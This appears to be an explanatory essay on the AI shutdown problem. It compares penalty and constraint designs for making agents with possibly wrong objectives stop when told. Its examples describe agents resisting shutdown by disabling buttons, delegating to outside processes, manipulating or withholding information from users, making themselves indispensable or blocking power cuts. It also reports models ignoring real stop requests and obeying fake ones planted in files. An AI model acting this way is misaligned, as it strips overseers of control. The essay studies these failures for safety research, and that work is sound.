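# Do shutdown-compliant policies exist when an AI's objective is wrong?

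## The shutdown problem and what it means for a compliant policy to exist

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that stops when the people in charge tell it to, does not interfere with their decision to stop it, and otherwise does its job competently. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, framed it for agents that pursue a numerical objective, and assumed from the start that the objective might be wrong. A stop instruction matters most when the objective is wrong, since people would have little to correct in an agent with the right one. But obedience is also hardest to count on then, because the agent uses the faulty objective to choose its behaviour.

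### A robot that fetches coffee

Suppose an office robot fetches coffee from a machine down the corridor. At any moment it is in some state, such as at the desk, at the machine, or off. In each state it can take one of several actions, and each action leads to a next state with some probability, because people or trolleys may be in the way. Adding a reward for each step gives a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent acting over time. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, list its components as states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an early one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so anything the robot must remember, including whether someone has pressed its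 stop button, has to be part of the state. Gunter and colleagues model shutdown as a set of states that the agent cannot leave.

A policy is a rule that specifies the robot's action in each state, or the probability of each action. A utility function scores a whole course of events. In a Markov decision process, that score is usually the discounted sum of the rewards. Expected utility is the average score, weighted by the probability of each course of events under the policy. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

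Suppose a hot coffee on the desk scores 1, no coffee scores 0, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press the stop button while the robot is on its way, perhaps because the floor is wet. A robot that walks to the machine and stops if someone presses the button has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. A robot that first tapes over its button loses a minute, so the coffee arrives a bit cooler and scores 0.98, but it always arrives, which gives this robot the higher expected utility of 0.98.

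The example assigns no value to survival itself. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the point, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Soares and colleagues argue that, for almost any utility function, an agent can reach higher values by continuing to operate, and so has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argue by counting that most reward functions could favour staying on. Suppose a reward function makes switching off the best move. If the reward for the off state is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can revisit repeatedly, switching off is no longer the best move, provided the agent discounts the future only slightly. There may be a great many such states, so functions that favour staying on can far outnumber those that favour shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*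 (Thorstad, 2026) criticises this argument. The count gives the probability that a trained agent will favour staying on only if training is equally likely to produce each of these functions, which Thorstad finds implausible for systems that generalise from experience. Thorstad adds that an agent may have many goals at once, and some, such as respect for people's wishes, may conflict with self-preservation. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reports another objection from the philosophical literature, in which Gallow concludes that an agent with randomly selected desires has no better than even odds of choosing what promotes its survival.

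Gunter and colleagues describe one exception, an earlier model in which shutdown gives zero reward and every other reward is negative. The optimal agent in that model reaches the off state as quickly as it can.

A shutdown requirement has to hold for whichever objective the system ends up with, so resolving the dispute over "most" helps someone writing the requirement less than one might expect. Even the coffee objective, which is very ordinary, gives the system a reason to use the tape.

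### What corrigibility asks for

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and they list four requirements. First, the agent must tolerate, and preferably help with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. A robot that tapes over its shutdown button fails this requirement. Second, the agent must not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. Third, it should tend to repair safety measures such as the shutdown button when they break, or at least to report the breakage. Fourth, it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct or stop the system even as the system modifies itself or creates new agents, so a robot that leaves its own button alone but sends out a helper without one is not corrigible.

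To get something they could prove theorems about, they shrank the world to three moments: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers supply two utility functions. The ordinary objective, U_N, is their first attempt to write down what they want, and Soares and colleagues treat it as untrusted. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets at least these conditions:

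1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to get someone else to.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

They knew of no U that meets all five conditions, and they saw a tension between the last two. A robot that spends time making its helpers stoppable has less time for U_N, and nobody had worked out how much time it should spend on this. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) later claimed to describe agents that satisfy all five. It also includes an agent that provably satisfies them but is still less corrigible than one would like, so the conditions may be too weak.

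### How an objective goes wrong

An objective can be wrong even when everyone involved acts sensibly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies reward functions learned from people's choices. People often choose a thing for what it leads to. For example, someone who dislikes vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for their health, and a standard learning method can record that choice as a liking for vegetables.

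Their smallest example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, an intermediate state gives −1, and the goal gives a large reward M. The agent must pass through the intermediate state to reach the goal, then returns to the common state, which it rarely escapes. Suppose M is 100 and the chance of escape is 1 in 100 per step. A full round trip then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward has one mistake. It gives 5 for the intermediate state, because people were pleased to see the agent get there. Under this learned reward, the round trip earns about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state forever earns 5. The optimal agent therefore stays there and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

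Marklund and colleagues imagine the same thing happening to an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the learned reward credits each short abstention from the compulsion, the therapist can keep producing short abstentions and never cure anyone, since a cured patient stops coming. They also apply the mechanism to shutdown. If people really want the agent to shut down, a learned reward may credit steps towards shutting down, and the agent then does best by staying on and taking such steps indefinitely.

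An agent that treats its objective as a guess about what people value may have an incentive to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence about those values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which errors in the reward model remove this incentive. The agent has to be uncertain about the right things, and whoever writes the model can specify that uncertainty incorrectly.

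### Four questions about existence

Call a policy shutdown-compliant if a shutdown instruction leads to shutdown with at least some required probability. To ask whether such a policy exists when the objective is wrong is to ask at least four different questions:

- Does any available policy in this environment comply?
- Does an agent that optimises this particular objective choose a policy that complies?
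- Is there one construction, meaning one way of turning an objective into an agent, that secures compliance for every objective?
- Is the resulting policy useful?

The coffee robot example separates the first two. Walking to the machine and stopping on command is an available policy that complies, but a robot that maximises expected utility picks the tape. Published definitions differ in a similar way. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) calls a goal corrigible if it gives no incentive to avoid proper updates or shutdown, which is a claim about what an optimiser would choose. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) defines its version by the agent's behaviour and its consequences, whatever produced that behaviour. A theorem about what an optimiser would choose therefore does not settle a question about how an agent behaves, or the reverse.

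Finding a single construction that secures compliance for every objective is harder than finding one for each objective, because the designer must choose it before seeing the objective. Suppose the construction is a fixed penalty for taping over the shutdown button. If coffee is worth at most 1, a penalty of 2 is enough. If a bug makes coffee worth 1,000, a penalty of 2,000 is enough. Every objective with an upper limit has some penalty that works for it, but no penalty works for all of them, since for any penalty there is an objective large enough to make taping over the button worthwhile.

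A misspecified objective tends to make the designer's task harder, because a person who sets a penalty from a mistaken idea of the objective's maximum would not account for the bug. A construction may instead take the objective as an input, so that a program could calculate the penalty from the true maximum of the actual code, including the bug.

A shutdown constraint avoids the race by discarding every non-compliant policy before using the objective to pick the best of the rest. If compliance is defined only in terms of the environment, the instruction and the shutdown event, the set of compliant policies is the same whatever value the objective assigns to coffee. A mistake in the objective can change which of these policies scores highest, but it cannot empty the set. Carey and Everitt prove the corresponding result for their own constraints: if at least one policy satisfies them, maximising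 the given utility function subject to those constraints returns a policy that satisfies them. Their one-line proof does not require the utility function to be correct.

Whether a compliant policy exists therefore depends on how compliance is defined. If the definition also requires a policy to reach at least 90% of the achievable score on the objective, the objective matters again, and with a bad enough one, no policy may qualify. Carey and Everitt's constraints fall between a definition that leaves out the objective and one that includes it. They require obedience (the agent shuts down when told), vigilance (the human asks for shutdown when it is needed) and caution (shutting down does no net harm). Vigilance and caution refer to the human's utility, not the agent's objective, so an error in the objective doesn't change which policies satisfy the constraints. But a designer who misjudges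 what people value, or how the environment works, will calculate the wrong set of policies and may not notice.

Åslund and Carey (2019), in *Corrigibility as Constrained Optimisation*, use the term "robust optimisation incentive" for an incentive to pursue the ordinary objective only within a shutdown constraint, or with bounded utilities that have the same effect. The name is slightly confusing because in operations research, robust optimisation already means planning for the worst case. For example, a delivery firm that is unsure about traffic might choose the route whose longest possible travel time is shortest. Åslund and Carey's agent instead maximises its possibly wrong objective among the policies that the constraint allows, without hedging over what the objective should have been. Its compliance with shutdown is robust to errors in the objective, but its performance on the real task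 can still be terrible.

### The agent that always shuts down

The simplest proof that a compliant policy exists is an example in which the robot switches itself off at once and stays off. This policy complies wherever shutdown is possible, no matter what mistakes the objective contains.

An agent that always shuts down can also meet Carey and Everitt's three stricter conditions: obedience, vigilance and caution. It is obedient because it shuts down whenever it is told to. The human cannot fail at vigilance, because that would require the agent's carrying on to be worse than its shutting down, and this agent never carries on. The agent can fail only on caution, in cases where stopping does harm, as it might for a system that runs an electricity network. Carey and Everitt say explicitly that their weaker property of "shutdown alignment", under which an agent shuts down whenever it needs to,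 allows agents to shut down too often. To prove that a shutdown-aligned agent must follow a vigilant human's instructions, they have to add a condition against indiscriminate shutdown.

The condition "wherever shutdown is possible" may not hold. Carey and Everitt's model has separate variables for the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown event, which covers any subagents. A robot that has already sent out a helper with no shutdown button can therefore switch itself off and still not count as having shut down. If the robot has already sent out such a helper when the analysis begins, there may be no compliant policy.

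*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) instead suggests building AIs whose only final goal is being shut down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an agent, if it had no access to its own switch, might misbehave until somebody pressed it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that they can overcome this danger. A policy of switching off immediately involves no such misbehavior, but it also completes no tasks. Gunter and colleagues call an agent of this sort "fairly safe" and "not very useful".

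Proving that a compliant policy exists is of little use without knowing what else the policy achieves, and researchers disagree about how much compliance reduces performance. Thorstad argues that some technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce it. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a conversion that makes nearly any goal corrigible "without sacrificing performance".

Some current systems also stop too readily. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) interrupted language models with shutdown requests during command-line tasks, and separately hid fake requests in the files and query results the models read. When the models had no way to check who had sent a request, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 47.5% of the genuine requests and stopped for none of the 32 fakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to comply with only 4.0% of the genuine requests but stopped for 26 of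 the 32 fakes, so anyone who could edit a file it was going to read had a good chance of switching it off.

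## Writing the shutdown requirement as a penalty or as a constraint

A designer can build the shutdown requirement into the optimisation either as a constraint or as a penalty for failing to shut down. Åslund and Carey compared the two and preferred the constraint. They also found that a penalty can work if the ordinary objective has known upper and lower limits.

### What remains when the agent cannot touch the button

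Much of the earlier work tried to stop agents from tampering with the shutdown button or manipulating the people who might press it. Åslund and Carey set that aside. They suppose that the agent cannot press the button or influence, even indirectly, whether anyone else does, and they ask what is left of the shutdown problem. They name three properties that a designer would still have to secure:

- **Shutdown incentive.** After a press, the agent favours policies that score higher on the shutdown utility, U_S.
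- **Shutdown ability.** After a press, the agent still has a policy open to it that scores high on U_S.
- **Optimisation incentive.** If nobody presses the button, the agent favours policies that score higher on the ordinary objective, U_N.

A reader of the post asked how an agent that cannot press its own button could be able to shut down. The reply was that the button is only a communication link between the operator and the agent. Someone could build an agent that shuts down without receiving a message, or one that receives the message and keeps running. Shutdown therefore depends on the agent's actions, including those it took before the message came.

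Of the four requirements in *Corrigibility*, the shutdown incentive covers one, tolerating correction, and shutdown ability covers two, repairing safety measures and keeping subagents stoppable. Åslund and Carey assume that the fourth, not manipulating the programmers, is already solved.

Suppose an agent runs a warehouse. At the start of a shift, it chooses one of four ways of working. The manager may later send a stop instruction, and the agent then either stops, along with everything it has started, or doesn't.

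| Action | Ordinary score | Probability that shutdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work and maintain the stop link | 6 | 0.99 |
| Delegate to outside processes | 9 | 0.60 |
| Neglect the link | 10 | 0.10 |

If the agent spent the morning delegating, there is a 40% chance that something keeps running after the shutdown instruction, even if the agent itself is willing to stop.

Utility indifference, an older method that Soares and colleagues analysed, fails in this way. After a press, it adds a compensation to the agent's utility, calculated so that the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. That removes the agent's reason to cause or prevent a press. But the compensation also cancels whatever the agent expects to lose on U_S, so neglecting the link has a total value of 10 in both cases, however large the penalty in U_S for a failed shutdown.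 Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will not give up any amount of U_N, however small, to keep its ability to shut down. Their example is an agent writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machines obey a stop command takes the agent any time at all, it leaves the feature out.

### An agent that plans for both messages

The causal counterfactual agent corrects this. Carey and Everitt call the method causal indifference and credit it to Taylor. The agent considers two hypothetical worlds, one with the button down and one with it up, and looks for a policy that does well across both.

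Its formula uses a piece of notation from causal modelling. Writing do(pressed) means setting the button to "pressed" by hand in the model, whatever happened beforehand, and working out what follows. This differs from learning that someone has pressed the button. A press that the agent learns about is evidence about its causes, such as an alarmed manager, and a press set by hand is not. Reconstructed from the verbal description in the post, the rule that Åslund and Carey examine is to choose the policy π with the highest value of

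E[U_N | do(not pressed), π] + E[U_S | do(pressed), π]

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* shows how to get almost the same behaviour without special notation, using a hidden three-sided die. With a tiny probability ε, the die lands on a, and an invisible mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same probability, it lands on b, and the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent gets utility only in the two rare cases, U_N if the die lands on a and U_S if it lands on b. It gains nothing by pushing or guarding the button, because the mechanism controls the button in both of those cases. It does have a reason to prepare for either button position, and it will tend to gather resources and put off important decisions until it can see the button.

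Let U_S pay k for a successful shutdown and nothing for a failed one. The second term of the formula is then k times the probability that shutdown succeeds, and k acts as the weight on shutdown. (Charging k for failure instead of paying k for success lowers every action's total by k and leaves the choice unchanged.) With a weight of 20, the warehouse agent compares these totals:

- Idle: 0 + 20 × 1.00 = 20
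- Maintain: 6 + 20 × 0.99 = 25.8
- Delegate: 9 + 20 × 0.60 = 21
- Neglect: 10 + 20 × 0.10 = 12

The agent maintains the link, as the designer hoped, and does so for any weight between about 7.7 and 600. Below 2 it neglects the link, between 2 and about 7.7 it delegates, and above 600 it stays idle rather than accept a 1% risk of a failed shutdown.

### What a faulty objective does to the weight

Suppose a misplaced zero makes the objective score delegation at 90. At a weight of 20, delegating totals 102 and maintaining still totals 25.8. Maintaining scores 84 points lower on the objective, but its shutdown probability is 0.39 higher, so its total is higher only if the weight exceeds 84 ÷ 0.39, or about 215.

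With two misplaced zeros, delegation scores 900. By the same calculation, the agent prefers maintenance to delegation only when the weight exceeds 894 ÷ 0.39, about 2,292. But at any weight above 600, it prefers idling to maintenance. The agent therefore delegates at weights below 2,250 and idles above that, and no weight makes it maintain the link. Once the faulty score for delegation reaches 240, no range of weights selects maintenance.

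| Score for delegation | Weights that select maintenance | Choice under "at least 0.95" |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | about 7.7 to 600 | Maintain |
| 90 | about 215 to 600 | Maintain |
| 900 | none | Maintain |

The right weight depends on an error that the designer doesn't know about. If the error is large enough, every weight produces either an agent that may not stop or one that does no work.

*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, points out that a penalty coefficient has no meaning by itself, because it only sets an exchange rate between quantities that may have different units. The manager can't tell from a weight of 215 how often the warehouse will stop, whereas "at least 0.95" is in the units the manager cares about. The paper also notes that constraints can reach trade-offs that a weighted sum misses, and the 900 case is an example. An agent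 that delegated 2.5% of the time and idled otherwise would stop with a probability of 0.99, the same as one that maintained the link, but would average 22.5 on the faulty objective instead of 6. Maximising a weighted sum never selects an action that such a mixture beats, so it never selects maintenance.

As with the coffee robot's fixed penalty, no fixed U_S with finite values corrects for every error in an unbounded U_N, because an error can raise a reckless action's value above the others by more than U_S can offset.

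Åslund and Carey made the argument more loosely, and the same reader asked whether they were inferring something from a hypothetical action that might not exist. The reader wanted an example or, better, a proof that one can always find such an action. Åslund and Carey replied that they weren't claiming one always exists, only that a designer can't guarantee that none does. This is the right standard for a safety requirement, and it means they have less to show than the reader supposed. A warehouse with no outside processes to delegate to and a link that can't decay might be safe under a modest penalty weight, but someone would have to know that in advance.

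Some action has to get the highest combined score, so it may be normal for a reckless one to do so. This is still bad, because the objective may be wrong, and shutdown may no longer be possible by the time anyone notices.

### Removing the unsafe actions first

Åslund and Carey propose treating the two goals in order. The agent first "satisfices" for shutdown, meaning that it secures a level that is good enough, and then spends whatever resources remain on the ordinary objective. The algorithm has two steps. It deletes every action whose expected shutdown utility, assuming a press, falls below a threshold t. Then it picks, from the actions left, the one with the highest expected U_N, assuming no press. In reconstructed notation:

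maximise E[U_N | do(not pressed), a], subject to E[U_S | do(pressed), a] ≥ t

If U_S is 1 for a successful shutdown and 0 for a failed one, its expected value is the probability of success. With t at 0.95, the algorithm deletes delegation and neglect. Idling and maintenance remain, and maintenance has the higher ordinary score, 6 against 0. Delegation's ordinary score could be 9 or nine billion without changing this result, because the algorithm compares ordinary scores only among the policies that remain.

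The mixture of idling and delegating shows why the test should apply to each action separately. Suppose the requirement were only that shutdown succeed 95% of the time on average, and that the agent could choose between actions at random. Under the worst of the faulty objectives, it would delegate with probability 1/8 and idle otherwise. Shutdown would then succeed exactly 95% of the time, and the agent would average 112.5 on the objective. But on the shifts when it delegated, the manager would have only a 60% chance of stopping it.

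A constraint can still fail if the agent's model of the warehouse is wrong. If the model wrongly puts delegation's chance of a clean stop at 0.96, delegation passes the first step, and the agent chooses it in the second because of its score of 900. The larger the error in the objective, the more thoroughly the agent exploits any unsafe action that the constraint fails to exclude.

Soares and colleagues had already objected to penalties on related grounds. They considered adding explicit penalties for deception, for blocking the button and for building agents without buttons. They thought an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would respond by looking for exotic ways to do so that fall outside the programmers' definition of deception. They consider any code that runs such a search dangerous, even if the search fails. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster design that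 burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil, which nobody would do.

A constraint may be open to the objection that it only counteracts the agent's objective. The agent still ranks actions by U_N, and the action it ranks highest may be one the constraint forbids. But Åslund and Carey's proposal has one advantage over a list of forbidden tactics, because its threshold applies to the result. A tactic that makes shutdown less likely fails the test even if nobody foresaw it, provided that the model predicts its effect. The objection still applies where the model is poor or "shutdown" is loosely defined, since an action can then score well on U_N and pass a test it should fail.

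### Bounding the ordinary objective

The argument against fixed penalties holds only if the objective can grow without limit. In an appendix, Åslund and Carey show that a penalty works if the designer limits how large the objective can get.

Suppose that U_N always lies between 0 and 1, that the agent pays a penalty θ if it fails to shut down after an instruction, and that at least one available action shuts down for certain. Let the agent's chosen action have an ordinary score u and a probability p of successful shutdown. Its total is u − θ(1 − p). The certain action pays no penalty, so its total is just its ordinary score, which is at least 0. The agent chose the action with the highest total, so

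u − θ(1 − p) ≥ 0

Since u is at most 1, it follows that θ(1 − p) ≤ 1, and therefore

p ≥ 1 − 1/θ

A designer who wants shutdown to succeed with probability at least 0.999 can set the penalty θ to 1,000. A penalty of 20 is enough for 0.95. The derivation depends only on the bounds of U_N, so the same penalty works for every objective within those bounds, whether or not the objective is correct.

The proof assumes that the certain action has a non-negative ordinary score. This follows from the limits of 0 and 1, but those limits are arbitrary, and the guarantee depends on the distance between them. If U_N can range over R points, the guarantee becomes p ≥ 1 − R/θ. On the warehouse's original scale of 0 to 10, a guarantee of 0.95 requires a penalty of 200. The penalty of 20 that worked well earlier guarantees only 0.5, and it did better than that because the original objective happened to be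 mild.

The assumption about a certain action matters more. Say the most reliable action available succeeds with a probability of only m. Comparing the chosen action with that one gives u − θ(1 − p) ≥ −θ(1 − m), and so

p ≥ m − 1/θ

If old wiring means that no action can do better than 0.97, a penalty of 1,000 guarantees 0.969, and even a penalty of a billion cannot guarantee more than 0.97. The penalised agent still picks an action, with no sign that it has missed the target of 0.999. Under a constraint set at 0.999, the first step of the algorithm deletes every action, so the designer learns that the requirement is impossible in this warehouse. The designer then has to decide what the agent should do when no actions are left, but that seems better than not knowing that the requirement can't be met.

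The method of enforcing the limits also affects whether the agent does any work. One method is to clip the score, so that anything above 10 counts as 10. With a penalty of 200, clipping gives the right result in all three warehouse cases. The agent maintains the link for a total of 6 − 2 = 4, and delegating scores 10 − 80 = −70 even with the bug. Another method is to divide every score by the highest one. If the bug has raised the highest score to 900, the score for maintenance shrinks to 6/900, or less than 0.007. The equivalent penalty on the new scale is 20, which subtracts 0.2 from maintenance for its 1% risk, so the agent idles. Both methods keep the guarantee about shutdown, but with division, an error in the score for delegating stops the agent from doing maintenance.

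Even without a bug, a bounded penalty is stricter than the constraint it replaces. Suppose θ = 1,000, chosen to guarantee a shutdown probability of at least 0.999. An action that leads to shutdown with probability exactly 0.999 has an expected penalty of 1, which equals the maximum task utility. It can therefore never score higher than a certain shutdown, although the constraint would allow it. At a probability of 0.9995, the expected penalty is 0.5, so the agent takes the action only if its task utility is at least 0.5 higher than that of the certain action. Bounded utilities thus secure the same minimum probability as the constraint, but the penalised agent will often give up useful work that the constraint permits.

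Carey and Everitt later proved a related result for the causal counterfactual agent. Suppose that some obedient policy is available and that, for every large enough penalty, the agent's best policies are cautious and leave the human vigilant. Then some penalty makes the agent both obedient and cautious, and leaves the human vigilant. They also show that this method improves on utility indifference because it requires only that some policy preserves the agent's ability to obey, while utility indifference's guarantee requires that the agent can still obey later whatever it does first.

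Every variable in their model has finitely many values, so each objective has a maximum, and the theorem gives a penalty for that objective only. Their definition of obedience requires shutdown with probability 1, and in the warehouse only idling achieves that. The penalty would have to exceed 600 under the original objective and 2,250 under the worst faulty one.

### The robust optimisation incentive

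The third property on the original list therefore has to change, because an agent that simply favours higher scores on U_N until someone presses the button will neglect the link. Åslund and Carey replace it with the robust optimisation incentive, which allows either the two-step constrained procedure or a weighted sum of suitably bounded utilities. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends the weighted sum to several ranked goals.

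They acknowledge that the agent may score very poorly on U_N in some environments, because it has to secure shutdown first "even if there are no remaining resources" for anything else. Suppose the warehouse moves next to a radio mast, and keeping the stop link working now takes nearly the whole shift. Maintaining the link might then score 0.1 instead of 6. The agent would still do it and move only a handful of boxes, although delegating would have scored 9.

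Losing the 9 points looks like a defect if the objective is right, but the points may be worthless if it is wrong, and the agent cannot tell which is the case. The designer can reduce the loss by lowering the threshold. With a threshold above 0.99, the warehouse agent can only idle.

The size of the loss also depends on what the agent has to prepare for. Åslund and Carey argue that the button should switch the agent off rather than give it a corrected objective, because preparation for shutdown is limited, whereas preparation for an arbitrary new goal may not be. A working stop link needs a transmitter and a regular test, and once those are in place, more resources add little. If the new goal were to make as many tables as possible, though, every extra plank and machine would leave the agent better prepared. If it had to be as ready as possible for table-making before it could attend to the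 warehouse, it would never get to the warehouse. Åslund and Carey expect the same problem with producing any new goods or doing new intellectual work.

The contrast holds only if the agent can stop preparing for shutdown. Soares and colleagues warn against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs, because it might spend valuable resources checking and rechecking that it could shut down if asked. For such an agent, another check always adds some tiny fraction of a percent, so preparing for shutdown has no natural end either. A threshold below 1 lets it stop. At 0.95, the warehouse agent can test the link, find that it is comfortably above the requirement, and return to moving boxes.

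### Crazy bets

Planning for imagined worlds can also lead to "crazy bets", which Åslund and Carey mention as a known problem with the causal counterfactual agent. They leave open whether their constrained version overcomes this problem.

*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* explains where the bets come from. The agent cares only about worlds in which an outside intervention sets the button to pressed or unpressed, so it acts as if a press doesn't depend on whether anyone means to press the button. Suppose the manager already has a hand on the stop button, and a press is 99% likely. A supplier offers the agent a contract that pays £100 if the warehouse is still running tonight and nothing otherwise. The contract is worth about £1. An agent that gives equal weight to the pressed and unpressed worlds, and has an equal use for money in both, will pay up to £50 for it.

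The agent will pay even more when shutdown is the second goal. U_S does not depend on money, so the agent loses no utility if the button is pressed and the contract turns out to be worthless. In the imagined world where the button is not pressed, the contract always pays, so the agent will buy it at any price below £100.

The constraint doesn't prevent this. Signing the contract doesn't change the probability of a successful shutdown, so the action passes the first step. In the second step, the agent assumes that nobody presses the button. So under the constraint as Åslund and Carey state it, the agent makes the same crazy bets, and the company could lose a lot of money to a supplier who can see the manager's hand. *Stop buttons and causal graphs* proposes another design based on a causal model. In a note added later, its author calls the design obsolete because it doesn't bet correctly on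 whether someone will press the button, which is much the same problem.

A natural repair is to let the agent use its real beliefs about the press. With the weighted sum, this brings back the danger that an agent wrongly sure that no press is coming will stop preparing for one, because the weight on the pressed world would depend on the agent's evidence. Such false certainty is a malfunction, and people need a stop button most when an agent is malfunctioning. The constrained agent could avoid this problem by keeping its threshold, which always assumes a press, and using its real beliefs only in the second step, where it would value the contract at £1. But an agent that maximises its real expectation of U_N also has a reason to prevent the manager from pressing the button. The repair is therefore safe only if the agent cannot influence the press, which Åslund and Carey assume but nobody could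 take for granted in a capable system.

The same neglect of evidence affects how the agent works. A manager walking quickly towards the stop button is a sign that something has gone wrong, and a sensible employee would slow down and look around. The causal counterfactual agent keeps working at full pace until the manager presses the button, because its calculation doesn't link the manager's alarm to the state of the button.

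The second problem in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* is more serious than a bad contract. In one of the agent's two imagined worlds, the stop button fails to go down, perhaps after the manager has pushed it. If it jams, the people in charge will try something else, such as cutting the power, which would lower U_N in that world. The agent therefore has a reason to stop them, for example by talking them out of it or locking the fuse box. A constraint on what happens after a successful press doesn't forbid this, since an agent that has locked the fuse box can still stop promptly whenever the button works.

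## Choosing what the constraint must require

A constraint on what an agent does after a stop instruction gives no protection if the agent prevents the instruction from being given. Åslund and Carey could leave this problem out because they assumed that the agent had no influence over the button. A system that talks to its supervisors does have such influence, so the constraint must also cover how the agent affects whether the instruction is given. Carey and Everitt worked out what such a constraint must require and proved how it benefits people.

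### From the agent's first decision to the human's utility

Their model is a chain of five variables:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

The agent makes a first decision, D₁, which may affect what the human sees or how the human responds. The human then gives an instruction, H, which is 0 to ask for shutdown and 1 to let the agent continue. The agent then makes a second decision, D₂. S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down. U is the human's utility, with 0 as the neutral level, and a policy is "beneficial" if the human's expected utility is at least 0. A long interaction is a series of these problems, one for each moment when the agent could shut down, with D₁ standing for all the agent's earlier decisions.

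The running example is a very capable chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Half of its users value the conversation (L = 1) and half would be better off without it (L = 0), and the chatbot doesn't know in advance which kind of user it is talking to. If the chatbot doesn't manipulate users, they give the instruction that matches their values, so H = L. If it does, they give the opposite instruction. The chatbot can then stop or carry on, for instance by opening a new chat window after the user asks to leave. Carrying on is worth 1 to a user who values the conversation and −1 to a user who doesn't. Stopping is worth 0 to everyone.

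This manipulation is cruder than the real thing, since it also drives contented users away, but it keeps the arithmetic short. Four policies are worth comparing:

| Policy | Obeys a stop request? | User asks to stop when needed? | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the user alone, obey | Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Leave the user alone, always carry on | No | Yes | 0 |
| Manipulate, obey | Yes | No | −1/2 |
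| Manipulate, do the opposite of the instruction | No | Yes | 1/2 |

### Obedience

The formula for obedience is

P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

The superscript means that the agent follows policy π. If someone set the instruction to "shut down" by hand, shutdown would follow with certainty.

A chatbot that always carries on talking disobeys users who ask to leave. Their losses cancel the other users' gains, so the average gain per user is 0. If three users in four disliked the conversation, the average would be −1/2.

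A weaker version of obedience covers only the stop requests that actually occur:

P^π(S ≠ 0 and H = 0) = 0

The two versions differ when nobody asks the chatbot to stop. Suppose a chatbot has no stop function, but no one has ever told it to stop. It meets the weaker requirement because it has never disobeyed. It fails the stronger one because a stop request would have no effect. A company that checks obedience by searching its logs for ignored requests is testing the weaker version.

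### Vigilance

A perfectly obedient chatbot can still harm its users by misleading them. In the third row of the table, users who would be better off leaving tell the chatbot to continue, and it does. They lose 1 each, while the users who would have enjoyed the conversation leave and gain nothing.

Carey and Everitt therefore add a condition on the human, which the agent's policy has to secure:

if E^π[U | pa^H] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa^H], then H = 0

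Here pa^H is the information the human has when giving the instruction, and U_{S=0} is the utility that would result if shutdown happened regardless of the instruction. So the human asks for shutdown if stopping is better than continuing, given what they can observe. The policy "ensures vigilance" if this holds with probability 1. Asking too often is allowed, so a person who always asks is vigilant however little they know.

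Vigilance depends on the person as well as the agent. The same chatbot might leave an alert adult vigilant but not a tired one, so verifying the condition for one group of users doesn't establish it for another.

The condition also permits some manipulation. Soares and colleagues required that a corrigible agent never attempt to manipulate its programmers. Carey and Everitt point out that under the vigilance condition, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, provided that the two actions together left them better off than stopping the agent would. It could even manipulate them into being vigilant. But they maintain that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown by threats, deception or withholding information.

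That seems too strong when the agent withholds information. Suppose nine conversations in ten are worth 1 to the user, the tenth is worth −5, and the chatbot can see the bad ones coming. If it hides the warning signs, the user can't tell the conversations apart, and continuing is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average. Stopping is worth 0, so a user who never asks to stop still counts as vigilant. If the chatbot displayed the signs, users would stop the bad conversations and the average would rise to 0.9. By hiding them, the chatbot avoids shutdown in a tenth of its conversations without violating the condition. Ruling this out requires a separate condition on what the agent discloses.

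### Caution

An agent can also avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose the chatbot persuades a user to keep every password and appointment inside it, and then becomes unpleasant to use. The user's utility is −2 if they keep using the chatbot and −10 if they lose it, so a vigilant user doesn't ask it to stop. The chatbot would obey if asked, so it also meets the obedience requirement, but the user is still left with −2.

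Caution closes this gap by requiring that shutdown do no net harm:

E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0

The dependent user's figure is −10, so the policy fails.

The formula averages over everything that might happen, so it doesn't guarantee that people can always stop the agent safely. Suppose a chatbot's conversations end when 99 users in 100 have already gained 1 from them. The hundredth user loses 50 because the chatbot was helping them through an emergency. The average is 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so the policy counts as cautious. A designer who wants to protect each user would have to impose the condition separately in each situation.

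### Why the three conditions together protect the human

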